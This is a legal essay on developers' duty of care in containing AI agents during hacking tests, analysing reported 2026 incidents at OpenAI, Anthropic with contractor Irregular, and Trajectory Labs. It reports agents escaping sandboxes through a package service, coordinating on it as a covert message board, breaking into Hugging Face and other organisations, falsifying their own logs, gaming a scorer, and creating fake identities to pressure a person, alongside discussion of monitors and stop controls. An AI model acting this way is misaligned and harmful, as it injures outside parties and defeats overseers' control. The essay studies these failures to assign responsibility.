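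A breach of containment does not prove that the provider's safeguards were inadequate. The EU AI Act's preamble provides for serious incidents that happen despite a provider's efforts to prevent them, and the CJEU has similarly accepted that appropriate security will sometimes fail. A poorly isolated test environment could still be a failure to mitigate risk, even if no agent escaped.

The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to give providers more guidance. Those that sign it must write a safety framework, as in California, but they can't freely choose which dangers it addresses, because the code names four, including loss of control and cyberattacks. Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't follow it must show in some other adequate way that they meet the law. The Commission can still examine whether a provider that signed kept its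 commitments. The Act gives a stronger protection, a presumption of conformity, to providers that comply with formal European standards once these exist.

The code also makes a report of the hypothetical break-in more likely. A signatory has five days to send an initial report if its model led to a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, even if nobody was injured. The Act may not cover the agent at all, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Article 55, however, refers to risks that may stem from a model's development. Containment matters most during tests of unreleased models, but a developer and the Commission could reasonably disagree about whether the Act covers such a test.

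The maximum fine is also larger, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

### What an outside audit is worth in court

California returned to the question of liability with SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called the law "a first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks.

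CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's history, records that an earlier version would have presumed a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified the model. The presumption would have applied in lawsuits over injury or property damage, and the claimant would have had to produce evidence to rebut it. This is roughly the reverse of the European rule for data breaches, and evidence would have been just as hard to get, since the software company in the example has no access to the developer's logs.

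The legislature dropped that presumption. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that someone performed an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. Certification by an outside verifier therefore gives a developer no immunity, but the developer can present the audit as evidence of care, and the court decides how much weight the audit deserves. The GDPR treats certification in much the same way.

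The practical effect is probably small, because a judge might well have admitted such an audit anyway. An audit could presumably also hurt a developer that ignored its findings of weak containment, as Illuminate ignored its outside assessments. The law does not require developers to hire a verifier, and nobody becomes liable solely for failing to meet one of its standards.

It is also unclear which standards will count. Amendments of 24 August removed a proposed state commission and the plan for the state to develop minimum standards. BSA, a software trade group that had criticised third-party audits, welcomed the changes. The clause about lawsuits still refers to a standard "identified under this chapter", but the remaining text mostly concerns criteria for choosing auditors. Courts may have to decide whether the legislature meant those criteria or the standards that working groups identify.

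### Complying with the document

Any government that sets security standards, as Australia's plans to, has to decide how much legal protection to give organisations that meet them. Certainty helps a small company, which doesn't have the resources to study two decades of FTC complaints but can work through a published list of controls. A list also reduces hindsight bias, because a jury applying Ohio's Act would mostly compare the company's programme with a framework, and knowing that a breach occurred would affect that comparison less.

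Critics object that companies will meet the written requirements and neglect the risk. Two earlier cases make this plausible: Capita's penetration tests missed the systems the intruder took data from, and ACL's plans for a cyberattack did not fit Medlab's technology. But neither company was trying to qualify for a safe harbour, so the cases do not show that safe harbours cause such neglect. Ohio's Act also rules out its simplest form, adopting a programme without following it, because a company must comply with its programme to qualify.

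The objection is harder to answer when a company follows its whole framework but ignores a danger the framework leaves out. Suppose the payroll company grows until a theft of its data would do $200 million of harm, enough that it would have to hire the night team under Hand's formula. If the framework did not mention overnight monitoring, the company could refuse to hire the team and still have a good chance of keeping its defence.

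AI developers have more room to do this because they write their own frameworks. Imagine that one developer promises to disconnect every hacking test from the internet, but once leaves a connection open for an hour by mistake. Another promises "suitable" isolation and leaves its tests connected all year. The second developer runs a much greater risk, but SB 53 makes it easier to penalise the first. SB 1047 would have made the second easier to penalise, because a court could have compared the quality of the two protocols.

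A short list of minimum controls would remove some of this advantage. For instance, a state could require developers to log all traffic leaving a test environment and to have someone available at all hours who can stop the test. An auditor could check both without deciding what was reasonable. But compliance should not be a complete defence, at least while developers are still learning which containment methods work. Otherwise, the law would protect a developer that followed an early list even after an incident elsewhere had exposed a gap in it.

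## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The break-in was like the hypothetical one above, but on a much larger scale. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published an investigation carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Neither report covers whether OpenAI took reasonable care in the legal sense, but together they give enough detail to apply that test.

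### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had to break into a target program and retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from attempting such tasks, because it wanted to measure the agents' full abilities. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install software through an internal package service that was connected.

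The tests launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of the later activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same work with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the later activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

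Many of the tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among these. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used the package service as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Agents also reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the service.

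About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They used access keys that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online and flaws in the company's own systems. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from a single server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. On the way, they broke into somebody else's application on Modal, a cloud platform.

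METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they acted on the assumption that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Its intent may matter to a criminal prosecutor, but a finding of negligence does not require malice.

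### Two months of warnings

The attack followed two months of similar behaviour on a smaller scale, which OpenAI describes in its report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed | No response reported |
| 13 May | One used a stranger's exposed access key to search Hugging Face for a file | No response reported |
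| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the package service; others wrote files to Hugging Face with exposed keys | Around this time, a team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Some took administrator's control of the package service | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Their activity crashed the service | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the service down and began rebuilding it |
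| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Some reached the internet again | No alert until 19 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could". "Could" describes a preventable incident, while "should" comes closer to admitting a lack of care, although the blog post also refers to hindsight.

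### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen it

By 7 July, OpenAI's systems had recorded nearly every element of the later attack. Agents had left one another messages, reached the internet, used strangers' keys on Hugging Face and taken over an internal service. OpenAI had also published work a decade earlier on reward hacking, which is cheating to earn a higher score. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering the takeover of its internal service. The judges in *Wyndham* thought a second break-in should have made the hotel company's legal risk obvious.

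OpenAI can answer that nobody had put these events together. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or what it meant, even though another team had seen signs of it in May. The May contacts with Hugging Face came from unrelated research. OpenAI also calls the attack the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, so there was no precedent to learn from. One of the METR and Redwood investigators later published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If specialists in AI risk were surprised, the attack probably looks more predictable now than it did in June.

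The point about the leaders is weaker than it sounds. Mukherjee and Chang cite a doctrine of US corporate criminal law that lets a court add together what different employees knew, because companies compartmentalise knowledge. A regulator enforcing a duty of reasonable care would not need that doctrine, because passing a warning from the team that sees it to the team that can act on it is itself a safeguard, and that safeguard failed at OpenAI.

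The point about precedent depends on how specific the foresight has to be. Nobody could have predicted this route into this company. But *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a proposal for how courts should handle harm by AI agents, discusses the argument that courts can treat alignment failures, in which a system pursues something its developer did not intend, as foreseeable in general even when each instance is not. If foreseeability is judged that generally, the case against OpenAI is strong. It was foreseeable on 7 July that an agent would get out through the package service and misuse somebody else's system, although it may not have been foreseeable that 700 agents would do so together.

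Incidents elsewhere also count. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. The public record does not show which of these cases OpenAI's security staff knew about before July, who had read the May logs, or why the on-call staff thought on 27 June that the test could continue.

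### Which precautions were available

Several precautions could have interrupted the attack:

- stopping the test on 27 June, or delaying the restart until somebody had explained the messages between agents,
- cutting the package service off from the internet during hacking tests,
- running OpenAI's existing monitors on these tests, and
- removing the tasks that no model had ever solved.

OpenAI has not published the cost of any of these measures, but their drawbacks clearly differ. Stopping one test causes some delay. Removing the unsolved tasks loses more information than it seems to, because the next model's success on a task that no current model can solve may be the first sign that it is more dangerous.

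Restrictions on the model itself would have interfered most with the test. After the attack, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the agents' tendency to attack the infrastructure around them more than 100-fold. But the July test was meant to show what the model could do without these restrictions, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI should have used them then. Isolation would have interfered less, because an agent with no way out of its sandbox can still attack the program inside it, provided it has the software it needs.

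In OpenAI's favour, it rebuilt the package service, removed the login that agents had shared and blocked the routes it knew about before restarting the tests. It also reported the flaw to the service's maker. The agents then got out through different flaws that nobody had known of. For an ordinary company that would be a good defence, because no patch exists for an unknown flaw. FIIG, by contrast, had left a known flaw open for four years.

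The defence is much weaker for a company running this test. ExploitGym measures whether a model can discover and exploit flaws in software. If the sandbox holds only as long as the agents find no new flaw in a service they can reach, the developer is relying on the model to do badly on the test. OpenAI had also just seen agents find one such flaw in the same service. A careful tester would have assumed that they might find another and asked what barriers there were between the service and the internet.

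Evidence of how developers usually isolate hacking tests would help either side, but little is public. The ICO could compare Capita with 16 other security services, but nobody has published a similar comparison of developers. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a note from the security advisory firm IANS, leaves open which controls the industry should adopt. The nearest comparison is with OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, whose customers can have a second model review risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. OpenAI therefore offered customers a control that it did not use on agents with fewer other restrictions.

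After the attack, OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment and shut down the research model and others derived from it. It now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation. It also paused some training and moved staff to security work, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". As with Capita's new analysts, these changes don't show that each measure was worth taking before the attack, and delaying one test in July would have required much less than the full programme.

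### Whether the monitoring was adequate

OpenAI had a tool suited to this problem. Its models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work, and OpenAI uses other models to check that text for signs of misconduct. Before the attack, these monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the hacking tests. A company that had considered where an agent was most likely to do damage would probably have monitored those tests first.

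OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it seems, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour during its investigation, with the benefit of hindsight. It has published no figures on whether the version it had in early July would have raised the alarm.

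It is also uncertain whether an alert would have stopped the attack. On 27 June staff received one, investigated, found the message board and let the test continue. If they had responded to a second alert in the same way, wider monitoring would not have stopped the attack. OpenAI's new rules address this by requiring staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

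OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring produced alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, so it had better visibility than South Staffordshire Water, which monitored only 5% of its computers. But none of OpenAI's systems detected hundreds of agents attacking another company over three days.

The outside investigation does not settle the dispute because, as Greenblatt explains, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside its scope. OpenAI set that scope and could redact any non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting choices, but it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the online forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive"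 and wanted outsiders to have the access that US transport accident investigators get. The authorities now investigating OpenAI may be able to demand the records that METR did not examine.

### How fast OpenAI detected the attack and gave notice

Hugging Face discovered the break-in first. It announced the incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected.

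OpenAI's first useful alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, more than 11 days after agents had regained access to the internet and nearly eight days after they first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's machines.

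On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. OpenAI realised it was responsible for the break-in when it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced the keys, a moment Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore gave notice quickly once it understood what had happened. Australian Clinical Labs took 24 days to give notice after accepting that it probably had to, and California's SB 53 would allow a developer 15 days even for a reportable incident. Five and a half hours is also much shorter than the 58 hours Capita took to isolate one computer. But these comparisons make OpenAI's response look better than it should, because the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, and a response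 fast enough for human intruders may be too slow for hundreds of agents working at once.

Agents had already used strangers' keys on Hugging Face in May. In its report, OpenAI does not mention warning Hugging Face or the keys' owners at the time, or say whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed. If nobody had, its monitoring failed, but if somebody had, OpenAI missed a chance to have the keys replaced and alert Hugging Face.

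### A duty to outsiders

In an ordinary data breach, an organisation fails to protect something entrusted to it, and European and Australian privacy laws reflect this by requiring organisations to secure the personal data they hold or handle. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Under those laws, a regulator might well question Hugging Face, the victim, first about the stolen data.

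With containment, the duty runs in the other direction, and the developer has to keep its own system from harming strangers. Data protection law barely covers this, but negligence law has long dealt with such duties, as in Hand's case of the drifting barge. Mukherjee and Chang cite the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes a duty of reasonable care. Nobody was physically hurt here, so Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that the duty also covers lost data, stolen keys and its staff's time.

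The direction of the duty also affects the rest of the test. A developer bears little of the loss itself, so it has less reason to spend money on prevention. Potential victims cannot negotiate for better protection because they don't know they are at risk. They also have little evidence. Hugging Face could study what happened on its own servers, but only OpenAI had the record of earlier escapes. A court that followed the European rule on the burden of proof would make OpenAI show that its containment had been adequate.

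After a breach, companies usually argue that they were themselves the victims of criminals, as Wyndham did. OpenAI also lacks that defence, because no outside criminal directed these agents. A developer can't easily blame the agent either. Yao notes that California's AB 316 stops a defendant from using an AI system's autonomous operation as a defence on its own. The law firm Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), written three days after OpenAI's disclosure, predicted that responsibility would stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control such systems, but said it was too early to tell whether OpenAI had broken any law.

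OpenAI could still argue that others share the fault, because users had left their keys in public and Hugging Face's software had flaws. Hand left the barge owner with a third of the loss from the sinking, and a modern court might likewise reduce what OpenAI owed. That would not settle whether OpenAI had taken care. The exposed keys were also a well-known weakness of the internet that OpenAI's agents might escape into.

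### One run and a hundred thousand runs

A developer also takes the same risk many times over. Suppose that a single test run has a 0.01% chance of ending in a containment breach. Anyone asked about that run could fairly call a breach remote. If the developer carries out 100,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

and the average number of breaches is ten. Even 20,000 runs would make at least one breach about 86% likely. The P in Hand's formula therefore has to describe the whole series of tests. A payroll company cannot choose how many people try to break into its network each year, but a developer decides how many agents to launch and knows the number in advance.

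This arithmetic also affects which precautions are worth taking. If the developer spent heavily on a better sandbox and halved the risk of each run to 0.005%, the average number of breaches would fall from ten to five, but the chance of at least one would still be about 99.3%. To bring that chance below 1%, the developer would have to reduce the risk of each run to about one in ten million. It could not confirm this by testing, because it would need some 30 million runs without a breach to be 95% confident. The money may be better spent on a monitor that halts every run at the first sign of an escape, since the developer should expect a breach and the monitor would limit the damage.

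OpenAI's agents were not independent, as this calculation assumes agents are. They ran on the same infrastructure, so many could exploit the same flaw, and they shared what they found. This dependence can make a breach less likely than the calculation implies, because no agent gets out if the shared infrastructure has no flaw. But it makes any breach larger. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 that joined the attack were 3.5% of them, or 350 times the rate in the example. Most did not have to find their own way out, because another agent had already posted one.

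No public document states what risk OpenAI assigned to a single run or to the series. Any estimate it made before 7 July would be among the most important evidence in any legal case. If it made none, a regulator could treat that as a failure in itself, given the number of agents involved.

### Yao's Reasonable Agent Standard

These difficulties have led legal scholars to ask whether reasonable care needs a more specific meaning for AI agents. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" with four duties for developers:

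- The system must describe any high-risk action and get a person's confirmation before taking it.
- It must show how certain its advice is and where the advice comes from.
- It must check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The developer or deployer must keep records that reveal any tampering.

Yao wrote before the attack, about a different situation. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. A request for confirmation would have prevented that. Yao argues that courts could check for such features without judging whether a model's output was reasonable, which would make the standard easier to apply than a general duty of care.

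The first duty fits the Hugging Face case in principle, because entering another company's systems is plainly a high-risk action. In practice, nobody is on hand to give permission during tens of thousands of automated test runs. The case also shows how a badly designed check could fail. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Permission has to come through a channel that agents cannot write to. The sandbox also has to contain the agents, since one that escapes may no longer pass through the checkpoint.

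The second duty doesn't apply here, because nobody was relying on the agents' advice. The third duty comes closest to what was missing. One agent wrote that its task had been an exploit challenge but that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", and a periodic check might have caught this. The fourth matters because some agents tried to falsify their own records. METR found false entries, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but outsiders can't check. Yao would let a court draw conclusions against a developer whose logs were missing or unreliable.

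Yao's method of dividing responsibility works less well. It depends on whether an agent chose an unauthorised means to an authorised goal or replaced the goal with another. In the first case courts would look at who controlled the means, and in the second the developer would face strict liability. An agent that attacked Hugging Face to learn how its own test was scored arguably belongs to the first group, while one that collected keys to benefit other agents belongs to the second, so a single attack would fall under two rules. The distinction is also meant largely to divide responsibility between a user and a developer, and OpenAI was both.

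The standard therefore doesn't fully define what care requires when containing an agent. Yao mentions sandboxes mainly as a way to enforce confirmation, although network isolation was the safeguard that failed in July. The duties to check an agent's course and keep reliable records would still belong on a short list of minimum controls. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that people may learn to click through confirmation requests.

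### Brittle safeguards as evidence of breach

Mukherjee and Chang would let courts judge a developer's care by its system's safety architecture. They hold the developer to the standard of an expert because the law takes superior skill and knowledge into account. Their approach extends naturally to treating brittle safeguards as evidence that the developer breached its duty of care. A safeguard is brittle if it works in ordinary conditions but fails completely when stressed in an unexpected way.

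That description partly fits OpenAI's containment. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt package service came online. OpenAI also relied on that one service both to supply agents with software without giving them internet access and to keep the thousands of agents using it from communicating with each other. When it failed, both protections failed.

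Such a design matters because it can greatly change the chance of a breach. Suppose each of two barriers fails in one run out of 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail in one run out of a million, and the chance of at least one breach over 100,000 runs is about 10%. If both depend on the same service, a single flaw can defeat both. The chance of a breach in each run may then stay close to one in 1,000, which makes at least one breach over the same 100,000 runs almost certain. Experts can check a diagram of the system for a shared dependency without knowing whether any agent ever escaped.

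But almost any safeguard looks brittle after it has failed. A court that inferred brittleness from the escape would be imposing liability for the outcome while claiming to apply a test of care, and the CJEU rejected that inference in the Bulgarian tax case. The argument is sound only if the evidence of brittleness comes from before the incident. A court could ask whether the developer had let a capable agent try to escape, whether there was a second barrier, and what the developer did after earlier failures. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox but does not describe the tests. The takeover in June is better evidence, because OpenAI knew about it when it decided to resume.

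Mukherjee and Chang also argue that a developer cannot call an outcome unforeseeable if its own system's logs contained a prediction of it. During the attack, one agent wrote that using a leaked key against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". A monitor could have found that message, but the agent wrote it too late to prove that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The logs from May and June are more relevant, provided somebody at OpenAI had read them or should have. If courts assumed that developers know everything in their logs, a developer could reduce its liability by recording less. Yao's proposal to count missing records against the developer would remove much of that incentive, so the two proposals work better together.

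## Breaches during tests run with outside contractors

OpenAI built the agents that broke into Hugging Face and ran the environment that failed to contain them. Developers also hire outside firms to test their models' hacking skills, partly because those firms offer a wider range of scenarios and an independent assessment. In these tests, the developer knows the most about the model, but the contractor usually controls the network it runs on. If an agent gets out, each company can argue that the other should have done something differently.

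### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched its own hacking tests for similar escapes. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into three organisations' systems in six of those runs.

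All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a firm that assesses AI models for security risks. The model had to find a secret hidden on another machine. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | What it reached | What it did when there were signs that the target was real |
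|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, including a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 computers that ran malicious software it had published, then further systems at a security company | Suspected that it was on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation |
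| An internal research model (one run) | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

The earliest of these breaches happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its hacking tests that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

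Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, noting that Claude used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw. That is a fair point about the models, but it strengthens the case for negligence, because an open connection is much easier to find beforehand than an unknown flaw.

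The review also missed at least one breach. In September, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude had broken into outside systems during tests in January, according to the Israeli news report *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* (ynet). Anthropic did not discover the breach until August.

### Irregular's other customers

Other developers had trouble with the same contractor. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that "a few" of its customers were affected, without naming them, and traces the problem to one scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company but failed to notice that it matched a real, little-known web domain.

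The instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In a few runs, models went to the real domain instead, where they took credentials and got into a production database. One model moved on to another website with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials. Irregular says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July.

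In August, Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) named Meta and Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi K3 model, as other developers whose agents had broken out of tests. According to Hexnode, a software vendor, OpenAI later disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. This incident closely resembles Irregular's scenario.

Irregular says the later disclosures involve the same underlying issue, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios. The unlucky name can explain only the first of these, so the common cause is the open connection. This matters for fault because even a careful firm might overlook an obscure web address, but internet access left on in three scenarios suggests that nobody was routinely checking the connection.

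### Blaming the contractor

Anthropic could answer a claim for damages by arguing that Irregular provided the environment. Under the common law, a company is usually not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, though courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work. The company remains liable for its own carelessness, for instance in choosing, instructing or supervising the contractor. European data protection law divides responsibility in a similar way. A controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, and its contract must allow it to audit them, but the processor has its own duty to keep the data secure. Under either approach, Irregular's mistake would not excuse Anthropic from taking care itself.

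Anthropic had particular reason to check that the tests were contained, because it ran the models without the filters and monitoring that accompany its public versions. It did this to measure what the models could do. It says the safeguards would have blocked the attacks, and accepts that removing them is safe only if the test is properly contained. Outsiders were therefore protected almost entirely by a network that another company had set up. Anthropic also told the models that they had no internet access without making sure this was true.

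The defence would be stronger if the developer had properly checked that the test was sealed and Irregular had then connected it to the internet without saying so, because the developer would have done most of what anyone could expect. Neither company describes anything like this, and Anthropic says that neither knew about the open connection. Australian Clinical Labs was in a worse position because it relied on its outside firm despite knowing how little that firm had examined. But a test of reasonable care covers what a company should have found out as well as what it knew.

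Irregular has an even weaker case for blaming its customer, since it designed the scenarios and chose the name. A court could hold both companies responsible and divide the damages between them. That would also be fairer to the victims, who cannot know which company left the connection open. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it presents this as a way of learning from mistakes, so a court should not treat it as a legal admission.

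### What a developer could check

The most obvious check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the test starts. This takes minutes, so the burden (B in Hand's formula) is close to zero. Anthropic lists validating every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Both this check and the check on fictional names have to be repeated, because environments change and people keep registering new websites.

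Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. It usually runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, so the risk adds up. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 independent simulations would be about 39%.

Live monitoring would catch some of what the first check missed. Irregular objects that this is hard, because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, and ordinary detection software flags the permitted ones too. The incidents also tended to happen late, after hundreds of steps. This is a good objection to software meant to judge whether an attack is legitimate, but a monitor that checks only destinations avoids most of the difficulty. Any connection to an address outside the test should raise an alarm, whatever the agent is doing. If a realistic test needs part of the internet,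 the tester can list the permitted addresses. Such a monitor would have flagged the research model long before it had scanned 9,000 targets.

Clear instructions are an even easier safeguard to provide. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if its instructions had explained which systems were in scope. But instructions are a poor substitute for isolation, since Opus 4.7 carried on even after identifying its target as real.

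Somebody also needs the power to stop a run. Anthropic evidently had it, because it halted every hacking test on the day it found the first suspicious records, but it lacked the information to use that power in April. A later case shows why a stop control should end the run or cut the connection rather than send the agent a message. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given them open internet access. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure somebody into accepting malicious code. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack", even after telling the model that it was dealing with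 real people. The attempt failed because the person refused the code.

A contract could specify who tests the connection and who warns the victims, give the developer live access to the logs, and let either company stop a run. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has described the terms of their contract in its account. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers to prevent further misunderstandings.

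### Common practice or a common failing

If several leading developers relied on the same environment, each could argue that it did what careful companies in its industry were doing. The evidence for such a custom is thinner than the number of incidents suggests. Onyx Digital, a personal blog, reports that the same contractor was involved in four of six disclosed incidents. Those four are good evidence about one firm's tests and its customers' trust in them, but they don't reflect four independent decisions about what care required. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". More disclosures have followed, but they cover only failures. Nobody has published how many developers tested their contractors' networks, or how many tests ran without a breach.

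A more basic problem with the argument from custom is that no developer claims to have routinely left tests online while telling the models that they were offline. Anthropic says that most of its hacking tests have no internet connection, so these tests departed from its normal practice by mistake. Developers may have commonly failed to verify that tests were isolated, but a court that followed *The T.J. Hooper* could find that the whole industry had been too slow to adopt an easy check.

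Some security specialists told Axios at a conference in August that agents going beyond their test environments was nothing new, and that it was surprising that AI companies lacked the controls to see it in real time. They have an interest in saying this because they specialise in defending against agents, but Onyx Digital's count supports them. Onyx found that in all but one case, the organisation running the test discovered its incident only after somebody else had disclosed one.

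There is no comparable agreement on whether hacking tests should have internet access. The AI Security Institute allowed it on purpose, and Irregular argues that some tests lose their value without it, because real attackers use the internet. That may justify allowing access, but a tester that does so deliberately can't later describe the open connection as a misconfiguration. It would have to show that its other safeguards were adequate.

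### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

By October 2026, testers had several published incidents to learn from. That month Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, was studying whether agents would misbehave when they had an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to problems that do not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and told them never to give up. Trajectory says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with its built-in safeguards switched on. Epoch has not independently verified which model it was. The table follows two news reports, TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* and GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*

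| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | About 40 looked for administrators' credentials and private logs on Epoch's live website, and some posed as Epoch staff | Epoch noticed and opened a message line for the agents; Trajectory found the activity in its transcripts and told Epoch the next morning |
| 23 October | Some realised that they were now working on a copy of the site and found their way back to the live one | Trajectory blocked the addresses they had used, and an agent found another |
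| From 26 October | They sent more than 65,000 requests to a decoy on Epoch's live systems | Epoch had agreed to further tests with internet access |
| 2 November | | Trajectory suspended all its safety tests |

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents accessed no private data.

Trajectory set the task and ran the environment, so it cannot blame a contractor. Google is closer to a manufacturer, and its responsibility depends on whether the safeguards it supplies to every customer should have stopped this behaviour. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that Google has been told about the tests, but that it is unclear whether the company has strengthened those safeguards.

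Trajectory would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Its agents used a shared store of software packages as a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had in July. Trajectory also had its own warning after 20 October. Blocking each address the agents had already used left every other route open, whereas a list of permitted addresses would have closed most of them.

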